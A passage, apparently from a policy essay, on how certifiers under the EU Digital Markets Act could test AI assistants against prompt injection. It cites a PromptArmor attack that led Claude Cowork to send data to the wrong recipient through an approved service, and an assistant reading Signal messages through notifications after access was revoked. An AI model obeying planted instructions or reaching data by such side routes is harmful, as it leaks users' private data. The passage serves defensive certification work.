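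A certifier can be stricter about unapproved transfers and revoked permissions, because software outside the model can enforce both limits. The certifier could test this by replacing the model with a simple program that obeys every planted instruction, as Iyer and Babu did in their experiment. If the data still cannot leave, the protection does not depend on the model's judgement.

The transfer test should include sending data to the wrong recipient through an approved service, the gap that PromptArmor used against Claude Cowork. When testing a revoked permission, the certifier should look for other routes to the same data. Revoking calendar access may achieve little if the assistant can still read calendar reminders, much as Muse could read Signal messages in notifications.

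A certificate can also go out of date quickly, since a provider may change its model or connect it to another service after approval. Bologa wants fresh assessments after such changes, and access paused where necessary. Providers would also have to explain in advance where data goes and what they will do if the assistant exceeds its authority. If Google and a rival cannot agree on a security claim, the Commission could appoint independent experts under Article 26 of the DMA.

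The hardest choice for certifiers is how many failures to allow in the malicious invitation test. If they allow none against a skilled attacker with unlimited attempts, probably no current assistant will pass. If they allow some, they could require rivals to match Gemini's score, which would be fair to rivals but would let every assistant be as vulnerable as Gemini. A better rule would combine a maximum failure rate with firm limits on what a hijacked assistant can send, buy or delete, and apply both to Gemini as well as its rivals.
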